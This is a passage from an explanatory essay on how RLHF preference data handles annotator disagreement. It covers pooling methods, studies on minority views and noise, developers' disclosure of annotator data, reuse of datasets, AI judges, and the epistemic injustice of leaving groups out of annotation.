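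If annotators compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting scores rank responses by their actual total wins, even if the model gets individual pairs wrong. This is because, with those scores, the model predicts each response's total wins correctly, and a response with a higher score always has more predicted wins.

Suppose a third reply, C, offers the grieving user a prayer. Sixty per cent of annotators rank the replies A, B, C. The other 40% dislike lists and rank them B, C, A.

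| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

B gets the highest score, even though 60% of annotators put A first. The fitted scores are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C, so the reward model predicts that 58% of people will choose B over A when only 40% do. In this case pooling helps the minority, because it favours a reply that nobody ranks last, so RLHF is not simply majority rule.

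This result, however, depends on the developer generating C. Without C, A beats B by 60 to 40. Including a reply that no annotator ranks first changes which of the other two the model learns to give. The choice of candidate responses therefore also affects how disagreements about the included responses are resolved in the reward model.

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, replaces the pooled score with the score of the worst-off group. It sorts annotators into groups with similar preferences, fits a reward model to each group, and trains the language model to maximise the lowest of the groups' average rewards. Suppose the 70% give A a score of 1 and B a score of 0, the 30% do the reverse, and both groups give a compromise reply 0.65. The average score is 0.70 for A and 0.65 for the compromise, so maximising the average trains the model to give A. MaxMin instead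 trains it to give the compromise, because the lowest group score is 0 for A and 0.65 for the compromise.

This method protects minorities better than pooling does, but it has several problems. The groups' scores must be on a common scale, which is hard to achieve, or a group that uses lower numbers will look worse off than it is. A group of 1% counts for as much as one of 70%, even when the 1% want something harmful. The method finds groups from patterns in people's choices, so it could in principle identify annotators who always choose the response on the left as a group and protect their interests. It also cannot help a widow whom nobody recruited, because she belongs to none of the groups in the data.

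### Does keeping disagreement make a better model?

Ali and colleagues tested this with real ratings. After the removals, they had 1,095 participants from the United States and Germany, who each rated five replies for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings in total. The replies came from a model without safety filters and answered prompts about gender, some of them crude. About three people rated each of the 1,761 replies, and on any given scale the raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the replies.

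The researchers then pooled the toxicity ratings in five ways and used each version to train seven small open models by direct preference optimisation. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' replies for toxicity from 0 to 1. These are the average changes compared with the untrained models:

| How the researchers handled disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
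| Averaged the ratings of each reply | −0.229 |
| Took the most common rating | −0.158 |
| Picked one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Used only replies on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Part of this could be because keeping every rating leaves about three times as many labels as keeping one per reply. But averaging also leaves one label per reply, and it did almost as well as keeping every rating. Unlike a majority vote, an average still reflects dissent, since one "strongly agree" alongside two "disagree" ratings changes the result. The averaging result is the study's best evidence that disagreement carries useful information.

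The poor result for unanimous replies is harder to interpret. If people disagreed on 85% of the replies, only about 260 were left to train on, and almost any method would do badly with so few.

Majority voting was also barely better than picking one person at random. Three people choosing among five ratings often reach no majority, and the researchers broke ties at random. A vote among ten people between two options might have done much better, so the 53% probably doesn't apply to other designs.

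How the researchers pooled ratings mattered more than whether men or women had given them. Keeping every rating instead of only the most common one lowered toxicity by 0.084, while training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered it by 0.035. A developer who recruits raters carefully and then takes a majority vote could therefore lose more from the vote than she gained from the recruiting.

Ali and colleagues conclude that inclusive methods improve safety, and the methods did so for the models and prompts they tested. But lower toxicity is only one outcome, and the study didn't ask people who had been in the minority whether they liked the resulting models better. It also used an AI judge to measure toxicity, which agreed with two human experts about 85% of the time on a sample of 50 replies.

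### When several answers are acceptable

Asking which response is better assumes that one should win. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead showed 20 Malaysians three responses to each prompt and let them mark each as acceptable or not. Their opening example is the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, including Sabah and Sarawak on Borneo, was formed in 1963. A reward model that learns only "1957" loses an answer that many people in those two states would give.

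Chua and colleagues based 107 prompts on topics from Malaysian online forums, social media and podcasts, and three participants judged three responses to each prompt. In 79% of cases, two or more responses were each acceptable to at least two participants. A developer who keeps only the top response would discard the other acceptable ones. The researchers connect these additional responses with Malaysians' different cultural, regional and religious outlooks.

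The 79% cannot support that explanation by itself. Participants were fairly generous, marking 625 of 963 responses as acceptable, or 65%. Suppose that every judgment were an independent draw with that probability, p, and that culture played no part. The chance that at least two of three people accept a given response would be

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.717

Putting 0.717 into the same formula gives the chance that at least two of the three responses pass, which is about 80%. The full comparison is close:

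| Responses that a majority accepted | Actual share of prompts | Expected from independent judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Two or three | 79.4% | 80.5% |
| One | 19.6% | 17.2% |
| None | 0.9% | 2.3% |

A second result has a similar explanation. When the researchers picked one winner per prompt, response A won 57 times, B 36 and C only 14, although majorities accepted the three about equally often (79, 80 and 73 prompts). With three judges, ties are common. If judges had accepted each response independently, at its own acceptance rate, and ties had gone to the response listed first, A would have won about 58 prompts, B 35 and C 14. A's lead may come almost entirely from breaking ties in alphabetical order.

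This supports one argument in *Hidden Consensus*, as a striking example of how picking a single winner can create a favourite that people didn't choose. But it weakens the paper's case for distinct cultural outlooks, because lenient judges with no cultural differences would have produced nearly the same counts. A pattern across prompts would be better evidence, such as the same people repeatedly accepting answers that take an East Malaysian view. Participants also wrote a short reason for every judgment, and Chua and colleagues cite cases in which a discarded response made sense from a local or practical point of view. Those reasons are better evidence of cultural outlooks than the 79%.

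### Telling noise from a minority view

Some disagreement isn't worth keeping. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check whether an answer expresses a preference before deciding how to combine it with others. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many had no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. In other cases, people care about the subject but form a preference on the spot, so it depends on what they happen to be thinking about.

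PRISM contains examples of both. One participant rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. That answer can be seen as balanced or evasive. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases of a participant rating identical responses to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. These proportions describe only the inconsistent cases. Some of the inconsistencies may simply reflect comparison, since participants saw each reply beside others, and a greeting could get a low score because a better one was next to it.

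The researchers then looked at what happens when a developer removes inconsistent annotators. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. For each annotator, they divided the variance of her ratings within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, by the variance they would expect from a random selection of her ratings. They treated a higher ratio as a sign of less stable preferences. Finally, they simulated panels of five people and took the majority's verdict on whether each prompt was harmful.

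The headline result is that removing the less consistent annotators reversed the verdict for 18.6% of prompts. In the detailed results, 17 of 150 verdicts (11%) changed when the panels came only from the more consistent half of annotators, and 11 changed when they came only from the less consistent half. The headline figure seems to add the two together. Even 11% is a lot for a step that developers usually regard as cleaning the data.

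The more consistent half also rated prompts as more harmful, by 13 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this to mean that unstable answers make the data too permissive. But the filter may instead be removing people with permissive views, because the ratio never compares two answers to the same question. An annotator who thinks one question about privacy is innocent and another is dangerous will have a high variance within the theme and be classed as inconsistent. Someone who rates everything about privacy as harmful will look reliable. Age, politics, religion and other characteristics explained very little of the inconsistency, so the filter probably doesn't remove a recognisable social group, but it could still remove people who share a point of view.

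Asking the same question again is a better test. The 70:30 split between A and B could mean that 30% of people firmly prefer B, or that everybody prefers A but clicks on the wrong response 30% of the time. The reward model learns a gap of 0.85 either way. If the developer repeats the comparison some days later, people with firm preferences will all give the same answer as before, while people who make random mistakes will do so only 58% of the time. Those who chose B the first time are even more informative, because all of them will choose it again if their preferences are firm, but only 30% will if they chose it by mistake.

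Repeating items need not cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between so that she doesn't answer from memory. They estimate that a 5% repetition rate would add $250 to a $5,000 job. The developer has to store which annotator gave which answer so that repeated answers can be matched.

Asking annotators the same question more than once reveals guessing, but not every kind of error. Annotators who understand "helpful" differently can each answer consistently, and the developer may mistake their different interpretations for a disagreement about values. An annotator may also give inconsistent answers without being careless, because she has sincerely changed her mind or is torn between two replies.

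Agreement between annotators is no guarantee either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* considers what would happen if long shifts or distressing material changed what people prefer. If s stands for an annotator's state while working, the data record an average over all the states that occurred:

P(A preferred to B) = average over s of P(A preferred to B in state s)

Random changes in annotators' moods would mostly cancel out as the dataset grew. But if a whole team were under the same strain and came to favour, for example, more soothing replies, the average would shift, and collecting more judgments from that team would not correct it. The annotators would also agree with each other, so the data would score well on an agreement check. The paper presents this as a hypothesis, without data on how often it happens. The same reasoning applies to anything that influences all annotators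 in the same way, including the developer's instructions.

Annotators' written explanations can reveal some of the information that their labels leave out. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, give an example in which people judged whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence says that technological advances generally come in waves, and the second that advances in electronics come in waves. Of 100 annotators, 82 said that the second follows, 17 that it might or might not be true, and one that the sentences contradict each other. The 17 have a reasonable case, since electronics could be an exception to the general rule. The last answer looks like a mistake, but the count alone can't show that, because that annotator may have noticed something the other 99 missed. Xu and colleagues report that explanations help put such cases in context without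 fully separating errors from real differences, and they regard the problem as unsolved.

How much doubtful disagreement to keep should therefore depend on which mistake would be worse. When annotators judge whether a reply gives the right dose of a medicine, a developer can check the answer and overrule a mistaken minority. When they judge a reply to someone in mourning, the developer has no such check, and deleting a sincere view probably does more damage than keeping a few careless clicks. Xu and colleagues point out that courts face a similar difficulty when judges disagree. The court issues one binding ruling by majority vote and publishes the dissenting opinions with it so that later judges can use them. A developer who has to release a single model can train it on a pooled score and still keep the individual judgments.

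## What developers disclose, keep and reuse

Individual judgments are far more useful when a developer also records who gave them. Suppose that ten annotators judge the same 100 pairs of responses and split seven to three on every pair. The same three people may have been in the minority every time, or each of the ten may have been in it 30 times. A model that follows the majority will never suit those three people in the first case, but it will suit everybody most of the time in the second. Because the vote counts are identical, a developer can tell the two cases apart only if a code links each judgment to an annotator.

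The code would not show what the three people have in common. Petrova and colleagues could find that age groups ranked models differently only because they had recorded everyone's age. Nobody can run the same check for disability in PRISM, because its researchers did not ask about it.

### What a record needs to contain

| What the developer keeps | What others can then check |
|---|---|
| A code for each annotator | Whether the same people keep losing the vote, and whether they answer consistently |
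| Annotators' backgrounds | Which groups are missing, and whether those present disagree |
| Instructions | Whether a choice shows the annotator's own view or the developer's rule |
| Rejected judgments and annotators | Whether cleaning the data removed a point of view |
| Filtering rules | Which step removed it, and what a different rule would have kept |

Readers can misread preference data if they don't know the annotators' instructions or how the data were filtered. In one part of its early work, Anthropic had annotators try to provoke harmful replies and then pick the more harmful of two. Someone who saw only the choices would think the annotators liked harmful replies. Anthropic also left out comparisons where the annotator had marked the weakest level of preference. Because it published this rule, readers know that near-ties are missing and won't conclude that annotators nearly always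 saw a clear difference.

*Silences*, a guide from Combatting Bias, a Dutch project on historical datasets, recommends that researchers document gaps in their data while they plan, collect and process it, and tell users about those gaps. One of its examples is a dataset of names from the Dutch East India Company that includes few women. Users who know this won't assume that the company's records cover the whole population.

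Published research often lacks the information in the table. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. The papers described recruitment for 90% of tasks and annotators' expertise for 87%. They made the guidelines available for only 34%, reported language proficiency for 24% and mentioned training for 19%. Papers that used people to evaluate models reported less than papers that built datasets. Reporting improved more slowly after about 2021, even though the field's main conferences introduced a checklist in 2022.

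A language model extracted these figures, and it agreed with a human-checked sample about as well as two human readers agreed with each other. The true rates are probably lower, because the researchers searched for papers that mention annotation in the title or abstract. They also caution that some papers may not mention annotator training that took place.

### Ten questions for six model families

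In *Decoding Alignment*, Ilias Chalkidis, a computer scientist at the University of Copenhagen, did a similar exercise for commercial models. He looked for answers to ten questions in the public documents on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen.

| Question | What the documents disclose |
|---|---|
| What are the objectives? | Helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, in all six families |
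| Who chose them? | Mostly the developer; no statement for Llama, Gemma or Qwen |
| Which comes first in a conflict? | A few instructions to annotators; nothing for Gemma or Qwen |
| How do annotators give judgments? | Comparisons of two or more responses, well described in early documents |
| Who are the annotators? | Demographics for early GPT and Claude models only |
| Where do the prompts come from? | OpenAI's customers, or the annotators themselves for early Claude and Llama 2; later answers are vague |
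| What did the developer filter out? | Some rules for GPT, Claude and Llama; nothing for Gemini, Gemma or Qwen |
| How many comparisons are there? | About 1.4 million for Llama 2; nothing for Gemini or Gemma |
| How do they train the model? | Through reward models or direct preference optimisation; little detail for GPT-5 and Claude 4 |
| Are the data public? | Only Anthropic's early data |

Chalkidis graded each answer from 0 (no information) to 4 (complete by the standards of open science). Only GPT, Claude and Llama earned high grades, and only for documents from 2022 and 2023. Later reports on these model families gave much less information or none. OpenAI also deleted the InstructGPT labelling instructions after releasing them, according to Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*. Lambert recovered a copy and now hosts it on his book's website.

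Companies may be keeping secrets, but Chalkidis suggests other reasons for the decline: their reports now concentrate on reasoning and agents, they may have had nothing new to say about human feedback, and AI feedback has taken over much of the work. The reason matters to anyone looking for a gap. If a company keeps detailed files on its annotators, an auditor could one day read them. But if a model did the judging, such files may not exist, and looking for them would be a case of what Valerie Johnson calls a false silence. The public documents do not show which explanation is right.

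The survey covers documents up to 2025, and one person did the grading. It also leaves out some of the more open developers, such as the makers of Olmo. But including Olmo 3 would have added little about annotators, because its preference pairs came from a rule and a GPT model. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected them.

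### Model documentation in 2026

OpenAI's description of its training data became less detailed between August and September 2026. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI listed among its sources information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate", and it used the same words in an August update. In September, the training section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentioned only "diverse datasets" and did not refer to human trainers.

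OpenAI may still have used them. A day earlier, it had completed the *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form that EU law requires, which states that "OpenAI and our vendors create data to help our models improve". The form has headings for public datasets, web crawling, user data and synthetic data, but none for human judgments. OpenAI described the work of its staff and vendors in two sentences under "Other sources of data". It also disclosed that it may train on people's use of ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, depending on their settings, but did not specify whether this includes their choices between two replies.

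Anthropic describes the data for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, as a "proprietary mix" of public information, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. The system card for these models has a section on crowd workers, as does the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. *Behold Mythos!*, a news report from DeepLearning.AI, nevertheless lists the training data and methods as undisclosed.

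*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from a harder test, because 55 indicators were new and only nine stayed the same. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

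Twelve of the indicators concern how a company acquires its data, including its main sources of new human-made data and its workers' instructions, pay, location and protections. OpenAI met one, Anthropic three and IBM all twelve. IBM's result shows that a company can disclose this much and stay in business. But even a company with full marks would not have to disclose that widows or people over 75 were missing from its data, because no indicator covers annotators' ages, beliefs or individual judgments.

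### The datasets that others reuse

Since most companies keep their comparisons private, the few public collections have had many users:

| Collection | Size | Whose judgments | Some of its users |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summary comparisons (2020) | About 179,000 pairs | OpenAI's annotators | Anthropic's early work, Llama 2 |
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF (2022) | About 160,000 pairs | Crowd workers in the United States | Llama 2 |
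| Stack Exchange votes | Millions of pairs | Visitors who voted on answers | Anthropic's early reward models, Llama 2 |
| NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 (2024) | About 12,000 pairs in the fuller version | Vendors' annotators | NVIDIA's Nemotron models |

Meta first trained its Llama 2 reward models on public datasets, including Anthropic's HH-RLHF, while it collected its own comparisons, and later combined the two. Someone using Llama 2 in Brazil could therefore have received replies influenced by US crowd workers whom Anthropic had hired for a different model. The influence may have been small, since Meta's own collection was almost nine times the size of HH-RLHF. Smaller teams have no such collection to offset the older judgments. Lambert notes that many of them skip human data and use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model.

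People tend to know less about how a dataset was made as it passes from one developer to another. Anthropic's 2022 paper described its annotators and their instructions, but the HH-RLHF dataset contains only pairs of conversations, one chosen and one rejected. A developer who downloads the pairs without reading the paper gets 160,000 "human preferences" and has no reason to think they came from crowd workers in a single country. This is a modest version of Trouillot's fourth moment, in which people settle what the past means. Such datasets also cover a narrower range of values than the label "human preferences" suggests. *Decoding Alignment* cites an analysis by Obi and colleagues (2024), who found that preference datasets mostly reflect the value of getting information and contain much less about well-being or civic life.

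Reusing a dataset can also keep tests from revealing a gap. Developers often test a reward model on comparisons held back from its training dataset. In the earlier example of undercoverage, a reward model that always favours response A will match 80% of the held-back judgments, but only 62% of the whole population's judgments and 20% of the missing people's. A second company that trains and tests on the same dataset will get the same 80%, and the two results will seem to confirm each other.

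### When a model does the judging

AI feedback extends this reuse, because the judge is usually a language model trained partly on people's earlier judgments. OpenAI discloses that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 generated synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra. Human trainers contributed to GPT-5.6, so some of their preferences probably reached Astra this way, although OpenAI does not say how much of the synthetic data involved judging responses.

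*TaP* (2025), which presents a method for generating preference data automatically, compared human and AI judges on 300 prompts. Human annotators agreed with one another almost 80% of the time, and AI judges did so more than 90% of the time. Humans and AI judges agreed with each other around 80% of the time, and at most 90%. *TaP* concludes that AI annotations reliably reflect human preferences.

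That conclusion is too strong, because a judge that ignores every minority view would also do well on this measure. Suppose that each pair of responses divides people in the same proportion, with a share p on the majority side. Two randomly chosen people will agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

For two randomly chosen people to agree 80% of the time, p, the share who side with the majority, must be about 89%. An AI judge that always sides with the majority would then agree with a randomly chosen person 89% of the time. It would match individual people more often than they match one another because it never sides with the other 11%. Real pairs of responses vary in how much they divide people, but this happens whenever the judge follows the majority. High agreement is good evidence that an AI judge makes few careless mistakes, but little evidence of whether it has kept disagreement that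 people would want to keep.

Written principles can fill some gaps in preference data. In its documentation for Claude 2, Anthropic contrasted the "explicit values" in its constitution with values that a model picks up implicitly from human feedback. Anyone can read an explicit value and object to it. Developers can also write principles that cover people whom nobody recruited as annotators. Anthropic's early annotators included few people with disabilities, but for Claude 3 the company could add a principle on disability rights without hiring anyone. Similarly, a developer could write one sentence instructing a model to offer religious comfort to a mourner who mentions her faith, even if no annotator had had the chance to choose such a reply.

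The drawback is that a few authors replace many annotators. If 5% of a population holds some view, a random group of 40 people has an 87% chance of including someone who holds it, while a random group of five has a 23% chance. Companies do not choose authors at random, and authors can write on behalf of people unlike themselves, as with the principle on disability, but only if they think of those people. An annotator can bring in a view that the developer never considered, if the responses give her a way to express it.

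Principles also leave the AI judge a lot of discretion. Under a principle of preferring the more comforting reply, the judge must still decide whether a list of ways to cope is more comforting than a question about what happened, and it will rely on what it learned about comfort in training. If its training data came mostly from young graduates, their idea of comfort may influence the verdict even though the principle mentions no group. *Decoding Alignment* cites an argument by Buyl and colleagues (2025) that developers give both annotators and AI judges too much unexamined discretion of this kind.

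OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra says the company's models follow "specific guidelines and model policies we've set", and OpenAI publishes its main principles in the Model Spec. Lambert points out that outsiders can read the Model Spec but mostly cannot check whether the training data and the resulting model follow it. Although they can dispute a sentence in it, they cannot dispute the thousands of judgments made in applying that sentence.

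Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend that researchers who use AI annotators report the exact model and version, the prompts and decision rules, the sampling settings and how they validated the results. These details would let others repeat the judgments. To find out whose preferences an AI annotator had learned, they would also need records of the training data for both the annotator and the models that helped train it.

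### Reasons for keeping data private

Developers seldom explain in public why they withhold preference data, so most explanations come from outsiders. Chalkidis thinks companies treat the data as valuable property in a fierce competition. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits discourage openness about training data in general. One company that declined to take part in their index said its team was too busy, and another said this kind of transparency does not suit companies that sell mainly to businesses. The second reason is hard to accept, because the index's three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses.

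Competition is a fair reason to keep the comparisons private, since a rival could train on data that cost the company millions of dollars. It is a weaker reason to withhold a table of annotators' ages and countries, which would not help a rival train a model. Detailed instructions fall in between. They could reveal what a company is working on, but a company that publishes the principles for its AI judges has already disclosed some of what it wants.

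Cost and contracts can prevent developers from releasing preference data even when they want to. Lambert reports that vendors' standard terms often forbid buyers to release it. A developer who wants to publish the data has to negotiate permission before signing, when a small customer may have little influence.

Privacy is the most serious reason to withhold data about annotators, and it applies most to the fields that are most useful for finding gaps. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), a study of models that imitate particular annotators, warns that a person's repeated judgments may reflect sensitive demographic, cultural or ideological patterns. Replacing names with codes may not protect annotators. Only one of the 19 people who answered OpenAI's InstructGPT survey was 55 or over. If each person's choices had been published with an age bracket, anyone who knew the team could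 have recognised that person and read all their choices. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also warn that reporting standards should not push researchers to collect sensitive details they don't need.

A developer can publish its instructions, filtering rules and number of rejected judgments without these risks, because they don't identify anyone. For the rest, it could let an outside researcher examine the data under an agreement and publish only group results. IBM meets the transparency index's indicator for direct third-party access. The researcher might report results only for groups of at least ten people, but in a team of 40 that rule would hide every group that made up less than a quarter of the team.

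## When leaving people out is a wrong

An outside researcher examining a company's data might find that none of its annotators belonged to a particular religious minority. Whether the company wronged anyone by leaving that group out depends partly on why it wanted the annotators' judgments. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto separates three purposes. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may give evidence, either about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they may exercise authority, so that their decision gives the company a reason to act because of who they are, even if the company disagrees.

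Suppose a minority makes up 4% of a country's population and its mourners stay at home for forty days after a death. A company builds a chatbot for the whole country. When a member of the minority writes about a loss, the chatbot urges her to get out and see friends, because its annotators all thought this was kind advice.

### One absence, three complaints

If annotators extend the designers' judgment, they should answer as the designers would, and the designers may overrule them. Coyne thinks worries about diversity are "simply misplaced" here, since a company looking for people who judge like its designers will tend to hire people who resemble them. The mourner can still complain if the designers wanted to comfort every mourner but chose annotators who couldn't tell what would comfort her. Coyne allows for this when he notes that designers may want to follow an outside standard, such as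 a community's judgment, and should then choose annotators who can track it. But the mourner makes this complaint as a badly served customer, and the company could meet it by hiring one knowledgeable consultant. If the company never meant to serve her, she would have to object to its aims instead.

If annotators give evidence, the company has lost knowledge, and how much depends on the question. Suppose it wants to know what share of the country finds the advice comforting, and 10% of the minority do, compared with 80% of everyone else. By the formula for undercoverage, leaving the minority out raises the estimate by 0.04 × (80 − 10), or 2.8 percentage points, which few companies would notice. But if the company wants to know whether the advice would hurt a mourner from this community, it may have lost all the evidence it needed, because nobody in the pool has the relevant experience.

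Annotators do seem to miss things for this reason. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) reports that people inside a region often flag exaggerated depictions of it as harmful, while outsiders may label the same depictions "representative". In *Label from Somewhere* (2026), annotators reflected on their own backgrounds as they worked, and some wrote that they had no first-hand understanding of disability or had trouble relating to ethnic minorities' experiences. They could tell that they were missing something, but they may not have been able to work out what it was.

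If annotators exercise authority, they act as what Coyne calls a "mini-legislature". He thinks they can have this authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the company agrees to let their decisions count. The minority's complaint is then that it had no say. Hiring a consultant would not resolve that complaint, even if the chatbot's advice on mourning were perfect, just as a citizen whom officials turn away from the polls can object to an election whose result she likes.

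| Purpose | Whom to recruit | How to read disagreement | The minority's complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers would | Probably error | The company did its own job badly |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Somebody is probably mistaken | The company lost what only members knew |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | Part of the finding | The company's picture of the community omits them |
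| Authority | A random or representative sample | A conflict to settle by a fair rule | Members had no say |

Few companies have given annotators authority, so members of the minority can seldom complain that they were denied a vote others had. Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. He reads Anthropic's early work as a search for evidence, since it mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. His examples of authority include jury learning, a 2022 method in which whoever runs a classifier chooses which groups decide its verdicts and in what proportions. Where annotators have no authority, the minority can still object, along with everyone else, that the designers decide everything. A company can obscure the designers' control by hiring annotators who agree with its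 staff and then presenting their data as the public's preferences. Responsibility for a bad reply then seems to pass to the annotators, though the designers kept control.

Coyne thinks the purpose should depend on the question. Companies may extend their own judgment on tone, where there is no fact to discover and they have an interest in how their product talks. They should seek evidence on the dose of a medicine and on whether a community finds a word offensive. For political controversies, he favours authority. His example, whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election, is slightly awkward because he accepts that the question of who won has a factual answer. A representative panel could reasonably decide whether a chatbot discusses elections, but not who won.

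The reply to the mourner involves several of these questions, including a factual one about whether it conflicts with a custom and a stylistic one about how warmly to word it. Coyne recommends collecting separate judgments on each. He concedes that this leaves open how to weigh the results when they conflict. He suggests asking which of the three purposes fits that question too, but somebody would still have to choose.

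### Representation and diversity

A representative pool matches the proportions of the population, while a diverse pool contains a wide range of relevant differences, whatever share of the population has them. A random panel of 50 people from our country would include two members of the minority on average, but none 13% of the time. Suppose a reply breaks a mourning custom so subtly that each minority member has only a 30% chance of noticing. With two minority members on the panel, at least one would notice 51% of the time. With ten, at least one would notice 97% of the time.

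A panel with ten minority members would, however, distort public opinion. If 90% of the minority and 20% of everyone else want the chatbot to mention prayer, the true share is 23%, but the panel's average would be 34% unless the developer weighted the ten members' answers down to 4% of the total. A developer looking for harms therefore has reason to recruit a disproportionate number of minority members, while one estimating opinion has reason to recruit in proportion to the population or reweight the answers. PRISM did some of each, with census-matched samples and country quotas.

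When annotators exercise authority, there is an obvious case for choosing them in proportion to the population, because each citizen then has the same chance of a seat. But Coyne notes a common view that minorities should have some influence even when they are too few to earn a representative. A minority with two votes in 50 will rarely change a result. Giving its members a right to be heard before the vote, or a veto limited to replies about their own mourning, would increase their influence without letting them decide everything else.

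### Being disbelieved and being misunderstood

A developer can also wrong someone specifically as a person who knows things. The philosopher Miranda Fricker coined the term epistemic injustice for this kind of wrong, and she explains its two main forms in a 2023 conversation with Stephen Law, *Think Interview*. One is testimonial injustice, in which prejudice makes a listener give someone's word less credit than it deserves.

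Fricker's essay *Silence and Institutional Prejudice* discusses the case of Duwayne Brooks. On 22 April 1993, a gang of white teenagers stabbed his friend Stephen Lawrence to death in a racist attack at a London bus stop. Brooks, who is black, was the main witness. The police assumed there had been a fight, took his distress for aggression and failed to follow up what he told them. The only senior officer who arrived before the ambulance did not ask him what had happened. Fricker counts this failure to ask as testimonial injustice too, and calls it pre-emptive. It insulted Brooks as a rational person and deprived the police of evidence they needed.

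Her definition requires prejudice. She contrasts the Brooks case with that of a flight attendant who pays little attention to a passenger's instructions in an emergency because he doesn't know she is a nurse. He has made an innocent mistake and has not silenced the nurse.

When no developer recruits a group of people, the obvious wrong to consider is pre-emptive injustice, which fits if somebody has decided that the group has nothing useful to say. The philosopher José Medina highlights Fricker's point that this kind of silencing depends heavily on context, so people may ask a group about one subject and never about another. For example, OpenAI reportedly used Kenyan workers to make ChatGPT less toxic, which is different from asking Kenyans how they would like a chatbot to talk to them.

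Many gaps in preference data have ordinary causes, such as a payment system or a vendor's choice of country. A sign-up form can exclude a widow who can't read its language, even if nobody thinks less of her. Fricker recognises this kind of exclusion but treats it as separate from disbelief. In *Testimonial Injustice*, a chapter of her 2007 book, she describes a social group that, for complex reasons, tends not to vote. Nobody in particular excludes its members, but they have no part in the democratic process. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) lists a related "prediscursive" injury, in which social conditions weaken a person's ability to contribute before she takes part. This concept fits the case of a woman who left school early better than testimonial injustice does.

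People who are in the annotator pool can more plausibly claim that they were disbelieved. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, write that giving every annotator equal weight may be an epistemic injustice. If most annotators don't notice an antisemitic trope, those who do will be outvoted, and the model will almost certainly cause harm. The outvoted annotators are like the people in Rodney Carter's account of archives who speak freely but whose words nobody acts on. By Fricker's definition, though, an equal vote isn't prejudice, since it would treat any other minority the same way. A reviewer who reads the dissent and dismisses it because of who wrote it comes closer to the Brooks case.

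The other form, hermeneutical injustice, keeps people from making an experience understood. Kenway, in *Epistemic injustice*, gives the example of a woman named Wood, who left her job in the mid-1970s after an administrator's advances escalated to assault. When she applied for unemployment insurance, the investigator asked why she had resigned, and she didn't know what to say. Nobody had yet coined the term "sexual harassment". In milder cases, Fricker explains, the person understands her experience, but the people she needs to convince lack the concept. Fricker traces both kinds of case to unequal influence over shared ideas.

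The milder kind fits preference data well. A member of the minority who joined the pool could easily explain the forty days, but she would have to choose between two replies that both told her to go out. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024) calls the corresponding fault in a finished model "generative hermeneutical ignorance", meaning that the model lacks the frameworks to understand some human experience. If people pick up ways of talking about grief from chatbots, such a model could also help keep the minority's ideas out of general use. But a missing option is not always an injustice. A programmer who dislikes comments in code can't say so on a scale that rewards comments, but programmers have plenty of influence over how people talk about code.

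A developer can include people and still treat them badly. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* also lists epistemic objectification, which means treating a knower as a mere source of information. A company might do this by collecting a community's judgments about mourning and ignoring the reasons behind them, and a community may have good grounds to refuse to take part.

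### Preferences that a developer should leave out

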